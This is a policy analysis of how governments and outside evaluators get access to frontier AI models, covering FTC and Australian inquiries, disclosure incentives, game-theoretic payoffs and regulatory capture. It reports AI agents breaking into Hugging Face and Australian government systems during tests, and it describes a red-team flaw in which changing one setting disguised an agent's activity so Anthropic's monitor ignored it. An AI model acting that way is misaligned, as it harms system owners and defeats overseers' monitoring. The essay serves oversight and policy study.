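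The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers, and it has taken action against companies that failed to protect consumers' data. An attack on another company's servers does not fit neatly within that power, but a misleading claim to customers about safeguards would be a familiar kind of case, which may explain the FTC's interest in marketing material. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

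By early December the FTC had announced no findings or lawsuit from the investigation. At a Senate hearing that month, its head of consumer protection was asked about Google and said he could not discuss non-public investigations, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*.

Forcing companies to testify doesn't guarantee useful answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appeared at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October only after the council threatened subpoenas, the council's speaker said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceXAI did not attend even after the city subpoenaed it. The executives who came testified under oath, but none would give a numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

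### What pre-release testing had missed

Pre-release testing would probably not have revealed the danger to Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test of its next product would have examined a different model. METR also thought the agents did things together that they could not have done alone, so an evaluator who tested the right model one agent at a time could still have missed the danger.

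METR could reconstruct what the agents did and much of their reasoning because OpenAI gave it the transcripts. It could not establish what OpenAI's managers knew in May or June, or whether they should have stopped the tests. Hawley and the FTC are asking about the company's conduct, and the FTC can demand internal messages and question executives under oath. The Australian inquiry got a senior executive to explain a decision publicly, but mostly had to accept what he said about the company's motives.

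So far, the public has learned most from METR's review, which had the weakest legal basis. METR published four weeks after reaching its agreement with OpenAI, while the FTC had published nothing after several months. The FTC may learn more, but much of what it finds could stay confidential unless it sues. The FTC's interest in METR could make developers more cautious about inviting reviewers. METR's private report to OpenAI contained material that the public version left out, and an investigator could demand such a document from either organization.

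Every kind of inquiry depends on what the developer recorded. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had recommended that developers retain specified information about their agents and give it to investigators on request. In the Hugging Face case, most transcripts had small gaps, and they lacked exact times for individual actions, which METR had to reconstruct.

### Why OpenAI took so long to tell Australia

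OpenAI's email reached Australia 83 days after the breach. The company may not have known for up to 54 of those days, because it discovered the breach only when it searched back through billions of agent runs. It then waited at least 29 more days to tell Australia. In mid-September OpenAI said it would take no more than 12 business days to publicly report incidents that needed a minor investigation. Its private email to Australia had taken about 20 business days from discovery. California's deadline for reporting serious incidents is 15 calendar days.

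The evidence supports slow checking and poor judgment about whom to tell more than deliberate concealment, though legal caution may have added to OpenAI's delay. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and a company's lawyers might want to know exactly what an agent did before admitting anything, which could explain the last month of the delay. But no public document shows that lawyers held up the email, and a company afraid of liability could have said nothing and probably not been found out. OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox for routine security tips, as if reporting an ordinary software flaw.

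OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack much sooner, within weeks. Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion and cut the agents off, so OpenAI would have gained little by staying silent. One comparison cannot show whether OpenAI disclosed sooner for that reason or because it discovered the larger attack faster.

### The price of disclosing first

Hawley wrote his letter two weeks after OpenAI let METR publish its review, and he used the review against the company. The FTC's first known document demands went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both reported incidents, although METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But Capelouto and Gold report that the FTC's investigation began before the OpenAI incident, so disclosure did not start it. The FTC also plans to send demands to more organisations.

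OpenAI lost more goodwill in Australia by reporting the breach late than it did from the breach. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", while Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" and criticised how it had sent the notice. OpenAI would probably have done itself less damage if it had phoned soon after finding the breach and deciding to report it, instead of emailing later.

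A company can also avoid trouble by not searching for past incidents. In early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, which used about 7,000 processors. A rival that searched less would save money and find fewer breaches to report. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. That may well be true, but how much the statement counts as evidence depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched.

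A victim or an employee may still expose a company that does not disclose a break-in by its agents. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. An OpenAI executive told the New York hearing that she did not know whether that was why they were fired, and that the company protects employees who report safety concerns. If staff at any developer believe they would not be protected, they are less likely to report a break-in, and their employer can conceal it with less risk.

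Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome this. Such a rule would require OpenAI's rivals to do what OpenAI has already begun doing voluntarily. But if the rule covered only incidents that a company had already discovered, a developer could still gain by not looking for them. To remove that advantage, Australia would also have to require developers to keep records of their agents' activity and check those records for intrusions.

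## What cooperation and compulsion give companies reason to do

The table compares the main cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Legal basis | Depth of access | Penalty for refusal | Use of findings against the company | What became public | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Voluntary agreement | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | None | Unclear, since the tester belongs to the Commerce Department | Tests of two American models from 2024 | Either side |
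| Pentagon purchasing | Contract and supply chain laws | Black-box tests on the Pentagon's own systems | Exclusion, for refusing "all lawful uses" | Yes, in buying decisions | Court records, without scores | Either side |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework | A near-final model for up to 30 days | None stated | Yes, under other laws | Almost nothing | Developer or president |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Export control law | Tests of the repaired safeguard | The ban could continue | Yes, in deciding whether to lift the ban | Mostly Anthropic's account | Commerce Department |
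| Britain's AISI | Voluntary agreement | Models with safeguards disabled | None | AISI has no enforcement powers | Selected results | Either side, or in practice Washington |
| EU AI Act | Statute | Everything the developer's staff can see | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is larger | Yes | Requests for information, but no evaluation so far | European Commission |
| China's approval system | Regulation | Documents, data samples and the model's answers | The service cannot launch | Yes | Names of approved services | Chinese regulator |
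| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Statute | Company records, with no express right to run the model | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes | A redacted report | State legislature |
| METR inside Anthropic | Private agreement | Roughly an employee's view, without model architecture | None | Not by METR, but an investigator could demand its reports | METR's findings, with limited redactions | Either side |
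| FTC investigation | Statute | Documents and testimony | A court can order compliance | Yes, in a lawsuit | No findings so far | FTC |

Evaluators have received some of their deepest access from companies that faced no penalty for refusing. This doesn't prove that voluntary access works better, because a company that invites evaluators in has usually decided that it can accept what they might find, and nobody publishes a list of the companies that quietly declined.

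### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally large developers must each decide whether to give government testers deep access to their next model. The payoffs below are invented. Company A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B gives access | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives access** | 4, 4 | −2.5, 6.5 |
| **A withholds** | 6.5, −2.5 | 0, 0 |

If two rival companies both give the government access to their models, testers find flaws before criminals do and customers trust the whole industry more. If only one gives access, it bears the delay and the risk of leaks, while its rival benefits from the extra trust and releases its own model sooner.

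Company A does better by withholding access, whether or not B gives it. If B gives access, A gets 6.5 by withholding and 4 by giving. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −2.5 by giving. B faces the same choice, so the two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both withhold and get 0 although each would get 4 if both gave access.

Now let the government penalise refusal. R is the expected penalty, meaning its size multiplied by its probability. A 30% chance of a fine that hurts as much as losing 10 gives R = 3. Let F be the expected loss to a company that gives access and then has the findings used against it, for example through a fine or a lost contract. Giving access is better for A under these conditions:

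- If B gives access: 4 − F > 6.5 − R
- If B withholds: −2.5 − F > 0 − R

Both simplify to R > 2.5 + F. The same holds for B, so both companies give access only if the penalty for refusal exceeds 2.5 plus the expected loss from the findings.

With F = 0, any penalty R above 2.5 is enough to make both companies give access. At R = 3, they get 4 each. With F = 2, R has to exceed 4.5, so a penalty of 3 is too low. Both companies refuse and get −3 each, which is worse for them than having no law, and the government still has no access. Raising R to 5 would lead both to give access, with a payoff of 2 each.

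F will often differ between companies, because a careless developer has more for testers to find. Suppose R = 3, with F = 0 for a careful company and F = 2 for a careless one. The careful company gives access and ends up with −2.5, while the careless one refuses and gets 3.5 even after its penalty. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in voluntary assessments, which can expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks while protecting those that don't take part.

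Careful companies also have some reason to fear findings, because the tests are imperfect. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said that evaluations become less accurate when they test groups of agents rather than single models. A company might therefore lose a contract over a problem that would never occur in real use.

A government could set F to zero by promising never to act on what it learns, but then it would have little reason to ask for access. It therefore has to accept some F and keep R well above it.

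### What the model leaves out

Companies release models repeatedly, and a developer may give access today so that its rival will do so next time. Suppose each company keeps giving access until the other refuses, after which both withhold forever. Let δ be how much a company values its payoff from the next release compared with the current one. With no penalties, giving access every time is worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + …, or 4/(1 − δ). Refusing once gains 6.5 now and nothing afterwards. Giving access is therefore better when δ is above 2.5/6.5, or about 0.38. If F = 2, giving access is worth only 2 per release, so δ must be above about 0.69.

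Companies can therefore cooperate without a penalty for refusing, but each must be able to see whether the other gave access. Britain makes this harder by refusing to say which developers submit models for testing. A company that expects its next model to decide the race may also care little about later rounds.

Real companies, unlike the two in the game, are not equal. A leak harms a leading developer more than a follower with fewer secrets to lose. A maximum fine of $1 million is negligible to Anthropic, but an export ban could have ruined it.

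The game also treats access as all or nothing. In practice, a company can grant access that sounds deep but choose what the visitors see. It can then avoid R, keep F low and still claim credit for openness.

OpenAI's newest arrangement with outside evaluators shows how hard it is to tell carefully limited access from access granted for show. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo may report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce, which is checking OpenAI's own tests,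 has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said this structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely on METR's review of the Hugging Face attack and knew how such visits go. In OpenAI's favour, the company disclosed many of the limits itself, and Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. The assessments are useful but fall well short of what Altman promised.

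Technical measures can make staging harder. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. A company that doesn't know the prompts can't prepare the model for them, though it can still choose which model to present.

### Starting with persuasion and escalating

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue for combining persuasion with sanctions. They arrange the regulator's options in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the bottom, with cheap and friendly measures such as advice, and moves up towards fines and bans only when those fail. In an online account also called *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite explains that companies cooperate at the bottom because they can see that the regulator can go higher.

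Using a related model in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, the political scientist John Scholz concludes that cooperation also needs an enforcement strategy that is "at once vengeful and forgiving" and companies that care enough about future dealings with the regulator to give up a quick gain from evasion. The second condition is much like the high δ in the repeated game.

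OpenAI's behaviour in June 2026 fits the theory well, since it accepted an informal request soon after seeing the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models. The EU's AI Act provides for several steps, from informal dialogue to a ban, and the Commission has so far kept to the milder ones.

Anthropic's experience fits less well. The company had cooperated with testing. The administration claims it refused to fix or withdraw Fable, but even if it did, officials went from a request to a ban in less than a day, skipping steps such as a short deadline for a repair or a limit on the riskiest uses. They were at least forgiving once Anthropic had repaired the safeguard, but the Pentagon has not been.

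A harsh penalty encourages cooperation only if a company can avoid it by cooperating. Suppose a company expects to lose 5 from a ban whether it gives access or refuses. The loss cancels out of each comparison, so withholding is still better by 2.5. Only the extra punishment for refusal counts towards R. If other developers concluded from the events of June that cooperation offers no protection, the controls would have given them less reason to cooperate than the severity of those controls suggests.

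The best objection to the theory is that many regulators can't climb the pyramid. Braithwaite acknowledges that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. Britain and the EU are rich, but they face a similar problem with American developers. Braithwaite's answer is "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator gets others to add to the pressure. Britain's plan to work with France, Germany and Canada could become an example if the four countries agreed in advance how to respond when a developer refused.

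A very harsh maximum sanction can also backfire. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects the idea that a "benign big gun" always encourages cooperation, citing evidence that nonviolent campaigns against governments succeed twice as often as armed ones. Armed struggle is only loosely comparable to a licensing dispute, but a developer that sees officials misuse a ban might give its lawyers control of every meeting.

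### Regulatory capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes under the influence of the interests it should control. The paper gives three reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise ask for help from people who have it, many of whom work for the companies.

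*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, points out that a regulator can be captured without anyone taking a bribe. It also warns that developers would try to influence such a regulator, and that universities, lawyers and media companies might press it to block products that threaten their work. Private governance has similar weaknesses. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn that private evaluators are exposed to capture as long as they depend on a few companies' goodwill. These writers work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they have a stake in the subject.

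The cases contain some evidence of capture. For example, the leading developers commented privately on the White House framework, and industry influenced the negotiations that removed New York's audit requirement.

Other facts are hard to explain as regulatory capture. A captured government probably would not have shut down a leading developer's best products or excluded that developer from military work. Illinois exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from audits, which makes its law a poor tool for keeping start-ups out of the market.

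The theory's greatest weakness is that almost anything can count as evidence for it. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a definition that covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". Anthropic's support for an audit law could be read as an attempt to burden its rivals, and its opposition as an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Critics can make the charge more precise by showing that a rule helps a particular company at the public's expense and that the company's influence led to it. The framework's secrecy meets the first condition, because large developers know rules that small ones don't, but no public evidence shows that the large developers asked for it.

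### Reading silence as bad news

Some economists would expect companies to reveal their test results even if no law required it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives the example of a driver who shows an insurer a good record to get a lower price. The insurer will then suspect anyone who shows nothing. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that everyone ends up revealing everything if they can prove any true claim.

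Suppose AI companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company can prove its score at no cost, and customers value each company by the score they expect it to have. If no company publishes its score, customers expect each to score 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The rest then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

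Disclosure costs can stop this process, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that small costs may not be enough. Silence survives only if disclosure would leave some companies worse off than if everyone assumed the worst about them and they paid nothing. If disclosure costs 10 in the example, companies with scores below 10 stay silent for this reason. Some higher-scoring companies then stay silent too, because everyone judges silent companies by their average score. Companies with scores from 0 to 20 average 10, and a company with a score of 20 would get exactly 10 after paying for disclosure, so every company below 20 stays silent. If the cost rises to 20, every company below 40 stays silent.

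Part of that cost is F, the loss a company suffers when findings are used against it. A government that punishes disclosed flaws more severely can therefore expect fewer disclosures, and the companies that stop disclosing will be those with the worst scores.

The real market shows partial unravelling at best. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, but xAI did not take part, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade, partly for its transparency, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The theory predicts roughly this pattern, in which better companies disclose more. But because the index rewards transparency, a safe company that discloses little could also get a poor grade. Customers also have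 not abandoned the companies with the lowest grades, although the theory implies that they should if silence is so damaging.

The theory assumes that outsiders know the silent company has something to reveal. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* notes that unravelling fails when outsiders don't know how much evidence a company has and the company can't prove that it has none. AI developers fit that description well, because a company that reports no break-ins by its agents may not have looked for any. This is the best objection to relying on voluntary disclosure, and it suggests a law should require companies to run certain tests as well as publish what they find.

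### Evaluators who need to be invited back

An evaluator that wants to test next year's model has to stay on good terms with the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost" (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

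METR is funded by donations and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but money alone can't get it access to an unreleased model. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to make its findings public. Each participating company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the Frontier Risk Report.

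The terms have since improved for some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators familiar to it control their own conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. Developers and evaluators have also discussed a rule that would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect secrets but make evaluators more dependent on the one company hosting them.

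There is direct evidence that these pressures affect reports. METR admitted in its Hugging Face review that it worried about discouraging other developers. It also changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. METR stood by its conclusions, but readers of the published version can't tell how much the emphasis and tone changed.

But a good evaluator has a reputation to protect. A clean report from an organisation that never finds anything is worth little, even to the company that receives it. METR has published embarrassing findings and been invited back. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw this uncovered, in which changing a single setting could make an agent's activity look as if it came from a different tool, so that the monitor would ignore it. Seven months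 later, Anthropic gave six METR employees much broader access.

Reputation gives auditors a reason to be accurate only if someone can eventually discover that they were too lenient. Engineers could recheck the Gujarat auditors' readings, but few outsiders can repeat a test inside an AI company. The reputation argument is therefore more convincing for findings others can check, such as a flaw in a public product, than for a judgment that internal controls are adequate.

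*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists proposed remedies, including pooled funding, rotating lists of auditors and a legal right to publish critical findings. Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Pooled funding would help evaluators that depend on fees, but it would do little for METR, which already has its own money. A legal right to publish would help METR more, as long as the company it criticized couldn't respond by ending its access.

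### Separating penalties for refusal from penalties for findings

Governments can make access more attractive by raising R, lowering F or both. Four design choices could help, and each has a price.

**Equal duties for rivals.** If every large developer must submit to the same tests, none of them gives its rivals an advantage by agreeing. The proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department, according to Kalkar and colleagues. But the same duty is a heavier burden for smaller companies. Two audits a year at $1 million each would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but only about 0.004% for Anthropic at its sales rate in the second quarter of 2026. A threshold that exempts small companies would also leave any dangerous models they have untested. And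 a national law can't put rivals on an equal footing if some withhold models from the country, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in Britain.

A law could bar officials from fining or excluding a company over a flaw that it reported quickly and repaired. In the game, lowering F from 2 to 0 reduces the amount that the penalty for refusal must exceed from 4.5 to 2.5. A private contract can't offer this protection, because courts and regulators may override it. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

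Immunity will let some companies escape punishment they deserve. A developer might report a flaw it had ignored for months simply to gain immunity. The law could limit this by protecting only the report itself. Investigators could then still bring a case based on other evidence, but they would have to do much of the work twice. The law would also have to let officials stop the sale of a dangerous model until the company fixed it. Though not meant as a punishment, this would lose the company sales, so F would never fall to zero.

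**Fixed timetables** let a developer plan its release around testing and prevent officials from prolonging a test to punish the company. Evaluators also need to know how long they will have. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen records that the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week.

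A fixed testing period will be too long for some models and too short for others. It delays useful products for customers, including those who would use them to repair their software. If testing isn't finished in time, officials must either allow the release without a result or extend the deadline and lose the benefit of having one. Companies can also prepare for a visit if they know its date. Charnock and colleagues suggest unannounced checks, which make it harder for companies to stage what evaluators see, but warn that these may disrupt training and that companies are less likely to accept them voluntarily. Evaluators who work inside the company throughout training could reduce the delay at the end, but few organisations have enough staff for that.

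A developer has less to fear from a test if the tester can't pass the results to a customer, which is a reason to separate the agencies that test models from those that buy them. The United States is instead bringing the two roles closer together. CAISI, industry's main government contact for testing, also helps the General Services Administration evaluate products, and the NSA, which assesses models, is part of a department that buys them.

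Strict separation would require the government to pay for two sets of tests, when it already has too few people who can run them. It could also let the army or a hospital buy a model with a flaw that the testing agency had already found. Congress could reduce that danger by letting the testing agency warn buyers of an urgent risk after telling the developer and giving it a chance to respond. Each such exception raises F a little, so the law would need to define "urgent" narrowly and have someone outside both agencies review how often the exception is used.
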